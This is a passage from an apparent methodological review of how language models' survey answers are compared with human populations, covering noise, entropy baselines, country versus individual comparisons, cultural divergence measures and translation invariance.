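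In OpinionQA the models are mostly far from all the groups, so the true bias should be well below the figures in the table. It could still matter for Mormons, a small group that the researchers list among those all the models represent poorly. It cannot explain why people aged 65 and over are on the same list, because there are many respondents in that age group. One remedy is to draw the same number of respondents from every group before computing the distances. Another is to estimate the noise and correct for it, as Eriksson and colleagues did. Their correction raised the average correlation between estimated and measured differences among societies from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, so noise in the data accounted for only a small part of the models' error.

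Counting the questions on which a group differs significantly from the model, using the tests that Hong and colleagues propose, makes small groups look better represented, whereas distances make them look worse. This is because the tests detect smaller differences in larger samples. With 1,000 answers from the model, the largest difference in cumulative shares must exceed 0.20 to be significant for a group of 50 people, but only 0.05 for a group of 2,000. A true difference of 0.10 will therefore usually be significant for the large group but not for the small one. People over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers were poorly represented according to both the tests and Wasserstein distance, which makes a sampling artefact less likely for those groups.

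For a ranking, it is more useful to test the difference between two groups' scores. Because both groups answered the same questions, a researcher can calculate the difference on each question and measure how much it varies. For DeepSeek-R1, the United States leads Chile by an average of 0.0024 over 144 questions. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.05 from question to question, its average would have a standard error of 0.05/√144, or 0.0042, and chance could easily produce a lead that small. The United States leads Egypt by 0.112. The standard deviation would have to exceed 0.67 for that lead to fall within two standard errors of zero, or 0.25 if the 144 questions overlapped so much that they were worth only 20 independent ones.

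### Changing the prompt

A second source of noise is the way researchers put the question to the model, though the evidence on this seems contradictory. The country scores that Liu and colleagues computed barely changed when they shuffled the options. The scores were just as stable when they cut the worked examples in the prompt from five to three or changed the percentages in them, with correlations of 0.97 or higher for all eight models. Changing the language of the prompt, or the survey wave used for comparison, has larger effects. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results hold across different prompt templates and option orders.

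Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with a number instead of the full text of an option. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, but the average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

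Khan and colleagues measured how far a model's answers moved, while Liu and colleagues measured whether the countries' scores kept the same pattern. If a change of format makes a model's answers match every country less well by a similar amount, the pattern stays the same. The models in the second study also gave percentages, which may be steadier than a single choice. A high correlation also mostly reflects the gap between the top and bottom of the list. If the country scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.99, each country's score still typically moves by about 0.004, which is more than the lead of the United States over Chile.

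The answer format can even create a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes and reported that it values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option and again found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time, and all the countries tied at 0.50. These questions concern preferences between countries, not resemblance to them, but removing the middle option could have the same effect in any survey.

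### Noise compared with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on this instability. They gave 12 models the ten values questions that Tao and colleagues had used, and computed three standard deviations for each question. The first, σ_seed, is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is run ten times with different random seeds. The second, σ_prompt, is the spread over 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The third, σ_culture, is the spread between the 12 models' average answers. They then divide the noise by the signal:

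NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no value because the model refused to answer. Across the other 117, the median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14 pairs. The question about the justifiability of abortion was the noisiest, with a median of 1.38. A larger model was not always more stable, since the ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

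The figure of 42% depends heavily on the definition of noise. Adding the two standard deviations gives a larger total than the usual formula for independent errors, √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). When the two are equal, a ratio of 1.4 by the first formula is only 1 by the second. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise, but an upper bound makes it easier for a pair to fail. However, they may have underestimated the noise for the commercial models, because they could not measure those models' random variation properly and recorded it as zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

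The ratio also applies to a single answer. Averaging over 30 prompts considerably reduces the random part of the noise, though a consistent effect of tone would remain. Most importantly for claims of resemblance, the signal in this ratio is the difference between models. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the ratio would be very high, even if that answer matched one country and no other. A high ratio means that answers to the question don't reliably distinguish the models. To test whether they show which country a model is closest to, a researcher would have to compare the noise with the spread between countries.

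Their results on the cultural map come closer to doing that. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 map units and Qwen 2.5 3B by 0.11. On a map built in nearly the same way, Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland, its nearest country. A shift of even half a unit could easily change which country is nearest to such a model. The general region is more reliable, since all ten models that could be placed on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the half associated with self-expression.

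The two other models could not be placed because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer on national pride. Dropping those questions would allow the comparison, but it would change the mix of topics and remove the questions on which countries differ most. Rewording them can also change the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to avoid a refusal. When they went back to the survey's wording, "How important is God", the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

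### Groups whose answers are evenly spread

A model that picks its answers at random has no opinions to share with anyone. It will still be closer to some groups than to others. In the worked example, a model that gives each option 25% is 0.35 steps from Z, 0.45 from Y, 0.49 from V and 0.95 from X. That is also the order of the groups' entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread:

H(G) = −Σ D_G(i) · log₂ D_G(i).

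With four options, entropy is 2 bits if each option gets the same share and 0 if everyone agrees. The table gives the alignment scores for random guessing, the model M, and a model that always answers "a fair amount".

| Group | Entropy (bits) | Random guessing | Model M | Always "a fair amount" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.81 | 0.883 | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| Y | 1.78 | 0.850 | 0.733 | 0.617 |
| V | 1.58 | 0.837 | 0.720 | 0.670 |
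| X | 1.32 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.683 |

Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ranking for random guessing always runs from the most evenly spread group to the least, because a group's divergence from even shares on N options equals log₂ N minus the group's entropy. The Wasserstein distance gives only roughly the same order, because it also depends on where the answers lie. On a four-option question, a group split evenly between the two middle options and a group split evenly between the first two both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the first group is 0.5 steps from even shares and the second is 1 step away.

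Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real models. They asked 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The groups' entropy predicted how well a model matched one demographic group compared with another, regardless of the model's training data or training method. If so, a ranking of groups may contain no information about the model's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues urge caution about treating models' survey answers as equivalent to those of human populations.

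The result suggests another explanation for the OpinionQA scores. For all four models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had trained mainly to predict text, similarity scores fell with every step up in income. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that these models learned from similar pools of writers on the internet. But the same order would appear if the models' answers were close to random and poorer Americans' answers were more evenly spread. For text-davinci-003, scores instead rise with every step up in income, from 0.692 for the poorest group to 0.708 for the richest. The researchers point to the educated people who rated OpenAI's models as a possible explanation. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option also tends to be furthest from evenly spread groups, as the last column of the table illustrates. Both income patterns could therefore come from how concentrated the models'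 answers are, even if the models don't differ in whose opinions they express.

Computing the entropy of the income groups from the survey data would show whether this explanation is correct. It works less well for ideology, because text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates best even when compared with the modal versions of the groups, which have almost no spread.

Random guessing is a useful baseline for this reason. In the example, M beats it only for X, by 0.117, and does worse than guessing by the same amount for each of the other three groups. These differences should not replace the scores as a ranking, because a model can beat guessing by more when a group's answers are far from evenly split. But a model that does not beat guessing for a group should not be said to resemble that group.

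In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) apply the same principle with stronger baselines. They had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict how individual people answered two surveys, given facts such as age, sex and education. A lookup table that returned the most common answer among similar people did at least as well as every model on American attitudes. On the WVS, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

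The entropy effect may not hold for recent models, since the 43 models date from 2024 or earlier. The effect should be strong for a model that spreads its probability almost evenly and should weaken or reverse for one that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Hong and colleagues saw signs of a reversal in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was further from people on questions where people were more divided, the opposite of what random guessing would produce. However, they compared questions rather than groups. Models that state percentages, as GPT-5 did for Liu and colleagues, can produce any degree of spread, so researchers cannot assume the direction of the effect. They can check it for each new model by correlating each group's score with its entropy and by adding a random guesser to the list of models.

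## Country averages and the people inside them

A claim that a model resembles Finland can mean that its answers are close to Finland's average answers, to the distribution of answers among Finns, or to the answers of individual Finns. A model can be close to one of these and far from another.

Suppose people in two countries rate a statement from 1 to 10. Country A averages 5 and country B averages 6, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.5 in both. One model always answers 6, another always answers 5, and a third gives each answer exactly as often as people in country B do. If people's answers roughly follow a bell curve, the models' distances from country B, in steps, are as follows:

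| Model | From B's mean | From B's distribution (Wasserstein) | From a person in B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always 5 | 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Same spread as B | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

The third model reproduces the population perfectly, yet its average distance from individuals is larger than that of the other two. Two people picked at random from country B also differ by 2.8 steps on average, whereas a fixed answer near the middle is never very far from anyone. A model therefore scores better against individuals by giving middling answers, even though a realistic spread of answers scores better against the distribution.

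### The cultural map

The best-known comparison based on country averages is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It uses ten items from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, priorities for the country, and the qualities children should learn.

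Factor analysis, a method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, reduces the ten items to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each score is a weighted sum,

s = Σ b_k · (x_k − μ_k) / σ_k,

where x_k is a person's answer to item k, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that item in the whole dataset, and b_k is the item's weight. A country's position on the map is the average of its people's two scores.

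Averaging people's weighted sums gives the same result as putting the ten national averages into the formula. The map therefore contains no information about disagreement within a country.

Reducing ten averages to two scores also lets errors cancel. A model that is less religious than Finns but expresses more national pride can land on Finland's point, because the first difference moves it towards secular-rational values and the second moves it back.

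Tao and colleagues used the same calculation for the models' answers as for the human answers. If the items measure the same thing in every country, GPT-4o's default closeness to Finland therefore means only that its two weighted sums were close to the Finnish averages. The model may not have answered each question as Finns do, and many Finns may be far from their country's average.

### A distance from population genetics

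*Which Humans* used a measure that takes account of spread. In his list of earlier studies, Libovický identifies it as the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how far populations have diverged. Applied to surveys, the answer options take the place of gene variants. For each group, the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ is

H = 1 − Σ p(i)²,

where p(i) is the share of answers on option i. The index for two groups is

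F = (H_T − H_S) / H_T,

where H_S is the average of the two groups' H and H_T is the value for the two groups pooled in equal parts. F is 0 if the groups have the same distribution, and 1 if each is unanimous but they choose different answers.

In the worked example with four options, the index between model M and each group is 0.099 for V, 0.122 for Y, 0.152 for Z and 0.275 for X. This basic form of the index ignores the order of the options, so X is again the furthest group. The index also rises when a model gives the same answer every time. If M always gave its most common answer, "a fair amount", its index with V would rise from 0.099 to 0.329.

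This complicates the finding in *Which Humans* that models are outliers among human populations in their answers to psychological measures. A model can be an outlier because its opinions are unusual or because its answers vary too little, and the index combines the two. The paper also found that models' performance on cognitive tasks most resembles that of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the resemblance declines with cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70). But a correlation across populations doesn't show which people within each population the model is closest to.

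### How much of the variation lies between countries

The fixation index is the share of all disagreement that lies between groups. For numerical answers, the corresponding calculation splits the variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance of the country means.

The variance within each of countries A and B is 2.5², or 6.25. If the countries count equally, each mean is 0.5 from the overall mean of 5.5, so the variance between them is 0.25. The variance between countries is therefore 0.25 / 6.50, or about 4%, of the total. A random person from country B gives a higher answer than a random person from country A about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical. For the countries to account for half the variance, their means would have to be 5 points apart, such as 3 and 8.

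Libovický's results suggest similar shares in actual surveys. He reports squared differences between national means from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). If the standard deviation within countries were 0.28 on his scale from 0 to 1 (2.5 on a ten-point scale), the between-country share of the variance would be about 3% for the first pair and 18% for the second.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews a debate among cross-cultural psychologists about how much weight to give national differences. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) argued that values vary much more within countries than between them. Patricia Greenfield (2014) saw the variety within countries as a sign that people adapt their values to local social conditions. Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defended nations as powerful cultural units around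 which individuals organise, with a stronger effect than demographic differences within countries or religions shared across borders.

A national difference can be real even when it accounts for a small share of the variance, and a national mean can describe a society well even if it describes its members badly. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the one-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the countries held a referendum and everyone above the midpoint voted yes, the yes vote would be about 42% in A and 58% in B. The measure would fail in A and pass in B, even though a person's answer reveals little about which country they live in.

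The between-country share also depends on how many questions go into a score. Suppose countries A and B differ by one point on each of ten questions. Averaging the ten answers leaves the national gap unchanged but cancels out some of the differences between individuals. If answers to different questions were uncorrelated within each country, the between-country share would rise from 4% to 29%. If they correlated at 0.3, it would rise to about 10%. The share can therefore be small for single questions and much larger for an index built from the same data, such as the cultural map.

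### Comparing models with individual Europeans

Wightman and colleagues measured how closely models match individuals, and how much of the variation in that match depends on where people live and their social position. They used the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel.

They selected 47 questions about values and opinions, on subjects such as trust, income differences, gay and lesbian rights, European unification and climate change. Twenty-one came from a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which draws on Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each of these 21 describes an imaginary person, and respondents say how much that person is like them.

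Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, received each question 20 times in English. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer and kept only the questions that all ten models had answered at least once. Most of those they dropped concerned controversial subjects or specific institutions. They then scored each person p against each model m:

A(p, m) = (1/n) · Σ [1 − |a_p(q) − a_m(q)| / R_q],

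where a_p(q) and a_m(q) are the two answers and R_q is the number of options. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

Overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but they may reflect how often a model chooses middling answers more than they reflect its opinions. Wightman and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer near the midpoint, although in their appendix they name Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. These three models have the highest scores. Comparisons between groups are more informative because every group is scored against the same model answers. The researchers also scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint, and concluded that midpoint answering could not explain the main group patterns.

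These are some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups (closer to the models first) | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is about one step on an 11-point scale, or just under half a step on a five-point scale. It is larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic. People with more education, higher incomes or a stronger interest in politics tended to be closer to the models, and religious people tended to be further away. The youngest and oldest people scored lower on average across the ten models, but this average is misleading because the models differed in which generations they matched best.

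Country scores might differ only because the mix of social characteristics differs between countries. To check, Wightman and colleagues gave more weight to respondents whose characteristics were unusual for their country, so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics. This reweighting barely reduced the differences between countries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country scores fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and for DeepSeek V4 from 0.0231 to 0.0228.

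Even after reweighting, the countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination, the social characteristic with the largest gap, so some of the apparent country effect may be religious. Israel's result also depended on how the researchers treated people whose characteristics were very rare in their country. One method raised its score from about 0.02 below average to roughly average, but two others did not.

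Wightman and colleagues then predicted each person's score from their country, their social characteristics or both, and tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. Country alone explained 7% of the variance for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 28% (DeepSeek V4) and 43% (Claude Opus 4.7). Most of the variation in how well a model matches people is therefore between people of the same country and similar social position.

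Letting the effect of each characteristic vary by country improved the predictions only moderately. Characteristics such as education and income therefore seem to affect how closely people's opinions match the models' similarly across Europe.

These percentages measure variation in how well people match a model, not variation in their opinions. People one step above and one step below the model's answer get the same score. Suppose two countries average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each. If a model answers 5, both countries match it equally well and country explains none of the variance in the scores. If the model answers 10, country explains 14%. This may help explain why country's share ranges from 7% to 28% across models that answered the same questions and were compared with the same people.

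The results also depend on what counts as a value. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 portrait questions, country explained much less of the variance for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it did with the broader set of questions, and much less than social characteristics did. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than social characteristics. The researchers suggest that the broader set may mainly capture a country's political climate and media. Two people may care equally about fairness and still disagree about whether governments should reduce income differences. The academic debate about nations and values has focused on abstract values like those in the portrait questions, so its findings may not apply to opinions on public issues.

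### Who counts, and how much

A national sample leaves some people out. The European Social Survey covers private households, so it excludes people in prisons and care homes. Eriksson and colleagues compared models with more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, but most of those people were university students. In 54 societies with enough students, students' average ratings had a 0.98 correlation with those of the full sample. This does not show that students answer like other people in their society, because the full sample was mostly students.

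Survey weights may make little difference to a national distribution. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six countries differ on six World Values Survey questions. Applying the survey's weights changed the result by only 0.8%. Weights could matter more for a small group, where a few heavily weighted people can have a large influence.

Researchers who combine countries must also decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a country of 80 million people averages 5 on a question, and two countries of 4 million each average 6 and 7. The overall average is 6 if each country counts equally, but 5.14 if each person does. A model that answers 6 therefore matches the average across countries but is 0.86 steps from the average across people. Equal weighting suits a claim about countries, while population weighting suits a claim about people,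 such as "the model resembles Europeans".

Wightman and colleagues decided against population weights so that large countries would not drive their results. The weights they did use correct the balance of respondents within each country, but a country with 2,400 respondents counts twice as much in the European average as one with 1,200. Chae and colleagues average the countries' distributions with equal weights, so sample sizes do not affect the average in this way.

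### Countries with several cultures

A national average can also describe nobody when a country contains distinct cultures. If 60% of the population belongs to a group that averages 3 and 40% to a group that averages 8, the national mean is 5. A model that answers 5 matches the national mean but is two points from one group's mean and three from the other's. The full national distribution may show two peaks, but it doesn't show which group is at which peak.

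*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method for estimating how far people share a set of answers. The method correlates the answers of every pair of respondents and finds the strongest pattern the respondents share. The share of variance this pattern explains indicates how strong the consensus is. The method then estimates the consensus answers, giving more weight to people who fit the pattern better.

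The study used World Values Survey questions on 12 topics. It classed countries by an index of ethnic diversity, with Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as single-culture countries and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as multi-culture countries. For each country, ten models answered under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers to compare with the human ones.

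On religious values in the multi-culture countries, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones on every question after rounding. The models' answers were also more alike than people's, and the share of variance explained by their common pattern was 0.167 higher. On happiness and well-being in the single-culture countries, the models matched only 36% of the human consensus answers, and the explained share was 0.305 lower than for people.

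The rate of matching answers did not differ significantly between single- and multi-culture countries on any topic. The difference in strength of consensus varied significantly between the two types of country only for happiness and well-being. With five countries of each type, the study could easily miss real differences. Ethnic diversity is also an imperfect guide to how divided people's values are. Because the 60 sets of answers came from ten different models, strong agreement among them does not show how much any one model's answers vary.

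### Links between one person's answers

A model can match a country's distribution of answers to every question without matching how individuals combine those answers. Suppose that in each of two countries, 50% of people support higher taxes and 50% support stricter immigration rules. In one country the same people support both policies, and in the other nobody supports both. The distributions for each question are identical, but the two countries have very different politics.

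To compare these links, Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across complete conversations for models. His self-correlation distance measures how far two such tables of correlations differ:

S(M, G) = √( Σ [r_M(i, j) − r_G(i, j)]² ),

where r(i, j) is the correlation between questions i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The same formula with one table alone gives its correlation norm, which shows how strongly the answers are linked overall. The published figures must involve some rescaling, because with 143 questions, each question's correlation of 1 with itself would already bring the norm to about 12. The figures can therefore be compared with each other but not with values from other studies.

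The next table compares three models with Americans, whose own correlation norm is 1.66. All three answered in English, and Libovický sampled their answers.

| Model and prompt | Mean squared difference | Correlation norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, with reasoning | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3, with reasoning | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |

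Of all the set-ups Libovický tested in English, Mistral's average answers were the closest to Americans'. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, well above the 0.64 to 0.95 found between human populations. Its answers correlated with each other too strongly, as if one of a person's opinions were enough to predict most of the others. Llama 3 matched Americans' average answers less well, but the correlations between its answers were more realistic.

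A simple baseline shows how poor Mistral's result is. If a model's answers to different questions were completely unrelated, its self-correlation distance from a population would be at most that population's norm, which is 1.66 for Americans and 1.06 for Iranians. Mistral's distance from Americans was only slightly below 1.66, and its distance from Iranians was 1.78.

The baseline also shows a weakness in the measure, which depends on both the pattern of the correlations and their strength. Germany and China are the closest human pair, at 0.64, while Germany and Britain are 0.72 apart. Germany and China both have weak correlations overall, with norms of 1.11 and 1.13, compared with 1.54 for Britain. Two tables of weak correlations cannot be very far apart, even if their patterns have little in common.

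Libovický concludes that the links between answers are more rigid in all the models than in people, but his detailed results include exceptions. When Llama 3 gave only numbers in English, its norm was 0.90, lower than that of any of the six countries, and its distance from China was 0.93, within the human range. A better match on averages also does not always come with worse links. The mean squared difference and the self-correlation distance had a correlation of −0.657 across Mistral's set-ups, countries and languages, but +0.279 for EuroLLM.

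Williams and colleagues correlate the two tables to compare their patterns, and compute the root mean square error to compare the size of the entries. Their tables show how the averages of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, vary together. Links between group averages can differ from links between individuals' answers. If Germans were on average less religious and more trusting than Latin Americans, religion and trust would be negatively linked across those groups, even if religious and non-religious people within each group were equally trusting. Neither of the paper's two methods for imitating groups reproduced the human pattern, so both failed to capture how groups differ, but the test did not cover how individuals combine their opinions.

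### Flattened and exaggerated differences

A model can imitate each country fairly well and still make the differences between countries too small or too large. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models about everyday norms, and the models' estimates made societies look too similar. For each situation, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of people's average ratings. The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the ratings did. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

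Within a society, the models spread their ratings across situations more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. They also often rated the wrong societies as more permissive. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

Chae and colleagues propose a measure that compares whole distributions. They first average the countries' distributions for each question and calculate each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. The mean over countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. They then compare the models with people:

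CDP = CD_model / CD_human.

A value of 100% means the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Below 100%, the model understates the differences, and above 100%, it exaggerates them. Chae and colleagues tested four models on six World Values Survey questions, with 300 simulated respondents for each of six countries. The table below shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, with the divergence between simulated and real answers within each country in the middle column.

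| Description of the respondent | Jensen–Shannon divergence | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Profile expanded from a one-line description | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed profile of traits, beliefs and lifestyle | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed profiles gave the best match within countries but removed almost three quarters of the differences between them. Such a loss barely affects the usual comparison, because national differences were small compared with the models' ordinary errors. When Chae and colleagues replaced every country's human answers with the six-country average, the divergence from the real answers was only 9.3% of the median divergence for the models they tested.

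Some of the flattening came from the design of the profiles. The detailed ones drew their traits from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German could easily have similar backgrounds. A CDP of 100% also doesn't show that the right countries differ in the right way, because it would stay the same if a model swapped the answers of Kenya and Germany.

A value of 439% can also arise when a model varies its answers too little within each country. If a model always answered 5 for country A and 6 for country B, it would reproduce the gap between the national means exactly. But all the variance in its answers would lie between the countries, compared with 4% among real people, and its answers for the two countries would not overlap. Because the two studies measured different things, the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested could understate differences between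 national averages while those that Chae and colleagues tested exaggerated differences between distributions.

Training on survey answers can make the flattening worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey responses from 14 countries and told them to answer as people with a given country, age, sex, education and so on. Training raised every model's match with individual respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the answers for people in different countries much more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the average difference was 37.9 for real people. For the models, it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 for all six afterwards.

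Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to neural networks' tendency to learn simple internal representations. The scoring may also contribute, because a model that cannot predict an individual's answer can still score well by choosing a common or middling one. A model can therefore match individuals better without learning how their countries differ.

Their measure of difference also captures little that is specific to culture. In the example at the start, two people from the same country differ by 2.8 steps on average, compared with 2.9 for a person from A and a person from B. Most of the difference between people from different countries would remain even if the national means were equal. A low value therefore shows mainly that a model has lost the variety among individuals. The number of different answers a model uses shows this more directly. For each question, people used 3.61 options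 on average, while the models used just over two before training and close to one afterwards.

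## Whether translated questions ask the same thing

Comparing a model's answers with survey answers from several countries assumes that people in all of them answered the same question. Most respondents answered a translation, which can make a statement sound stronger or milder than the original. Researchers also often question the model in English and compare its answers with those of people who never saw the English version. A low similarity score can therefore come from a real difference of opinion, from a translation that changed the question for respondents, or from asking the model a different question.

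### How surveys translate their questions

An international team writes each WVS questionnaire in English, and teams in each country translate and pretest it. Liu and colleagues report that the survey requires a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. Some countries translate into less common languages too. The seventh wave has questionnaires in seven languages for the Philippines and six for India, including several Indian languages that are the first language of far fewer than 15% of Indians. People whose first language has no questionnaire have to answer in another one.

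Countries that have taken part before keep their earlier translations of repeated questions. This protects comparisons over time, since a change in the answers cannot come from new wording. But it also preserves any translation mistakes, which then distort comparisons with other countries in every wave.

One common check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English without seeing the original and researchers compare the two English versions. This catches changes in meaning better than it catches awkward wording, because a stiff word-for-word translation often produces English that nearly matches the original. The European Social Survey uses team translation instead. Two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer to discuss their differences and settle on one version, which the national team pretests.

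Neither procedure guarantees equivalence. A language may have no adverb exactly as strong as "fairly", in which case even the best translation leads some people to choose an adjacent answer.

### How a translation creates a false difference

Survey researchers describe the problem with an equation for a person's answer to a question:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The attitude is what researchers want to measure, such as religiosity. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on the attitude, so it reflects how easy the question is to agree with. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

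In the earlier example, country A averaged 5 on a ten-point question and country B averaged 6. At least two situations produce that gap.

| | Intercept | Loading | Average attitude | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Country B, different attitude | 1 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 6 |
| Country B, milder translation | 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, people in both countries have the same average attitude, and the whole gap comes from a translation that is easier to agree with. If a model's answers matched country A's exactly, and B's distribution had the same shape but was shifted one step higher, the model would score 1 with A and 0.889 with B. The 0.111 difference is about as large as DeepSeek-R1's gap between the United States and Egypt.

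Measurement invariance has three levels, each adding a condition. Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same attitude in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, two people whose attitudes differ by two units might give answers 1.6 points apart in the first country and 0.8 points apart in the second. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and is normally needed to compare national averages.

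Testing this takes several questions about the same attitude. Suppose countries A and B both average 5 on three questions about religion, but B averages 6 on a fourth. A real difference in religiosity should affect the answers to all four, so the likely cause is that the fourth question's intercept differs between the countries. The usual test, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, applies the same reasoning more generally. Researchers fit the equations to all the countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries and then holding them equal, and check how much worse the second version fits the data.

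When there is only one question, it can't be compared with others, so an average of 6 fits both versions of country B in the table equally well.

### Habits of agreeing and choosing extremes

People also differ in how they use answer scales, regardless of the question. Some tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. Suppose opinion on a statement is evenly split in two countries, but in one of them a fifth of those who disagree say "agree" out of politeness. That country will record 60% agreement with the statement, and also 60% agreement with its opposite. A scale that includes both statements and reverses the scoring of one will therefore average 50%. If all the statements on a scale point the same way, the habit raises every score. An invariance test can then fail to distinguish it from a stronger attitude, because all the answers have shifted together.

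Other people tend to choose the ends of the scale. If the true answers to a four-option question are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, a public with this habit might give 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The average stays at 2.5, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.40 steps, which lowers a model's alignment score by 0.133. This habit could explain group Z's distance from the model in the worked example without any difference in opinion.

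People can also mean different amounts by the same answer. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say. Respondents also rated several imaginary people, described identically in both countries, and the researchers used these ratings to work out what each respondent meant by each answer. After this adjustment, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

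Models also tend to agree too readily, which is partly why Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, avoided direct questions such as "Do you support topic X?" A model with this tendency would look more similar to publics that share it.

### The dispute over World Values Survey scales

Researchers have disagreed most sharply about invariance in indices built from the WVS. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the two dimensions behind the cultural map and concluded that the questions do not form comparable scales across most countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, examined Christian Welzel's index, built from 12 questions on personal autonomy, gender equality, individual choice and people's say in public life. The index's assumed structure fitted the data poorly and was not invariant across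 countries.

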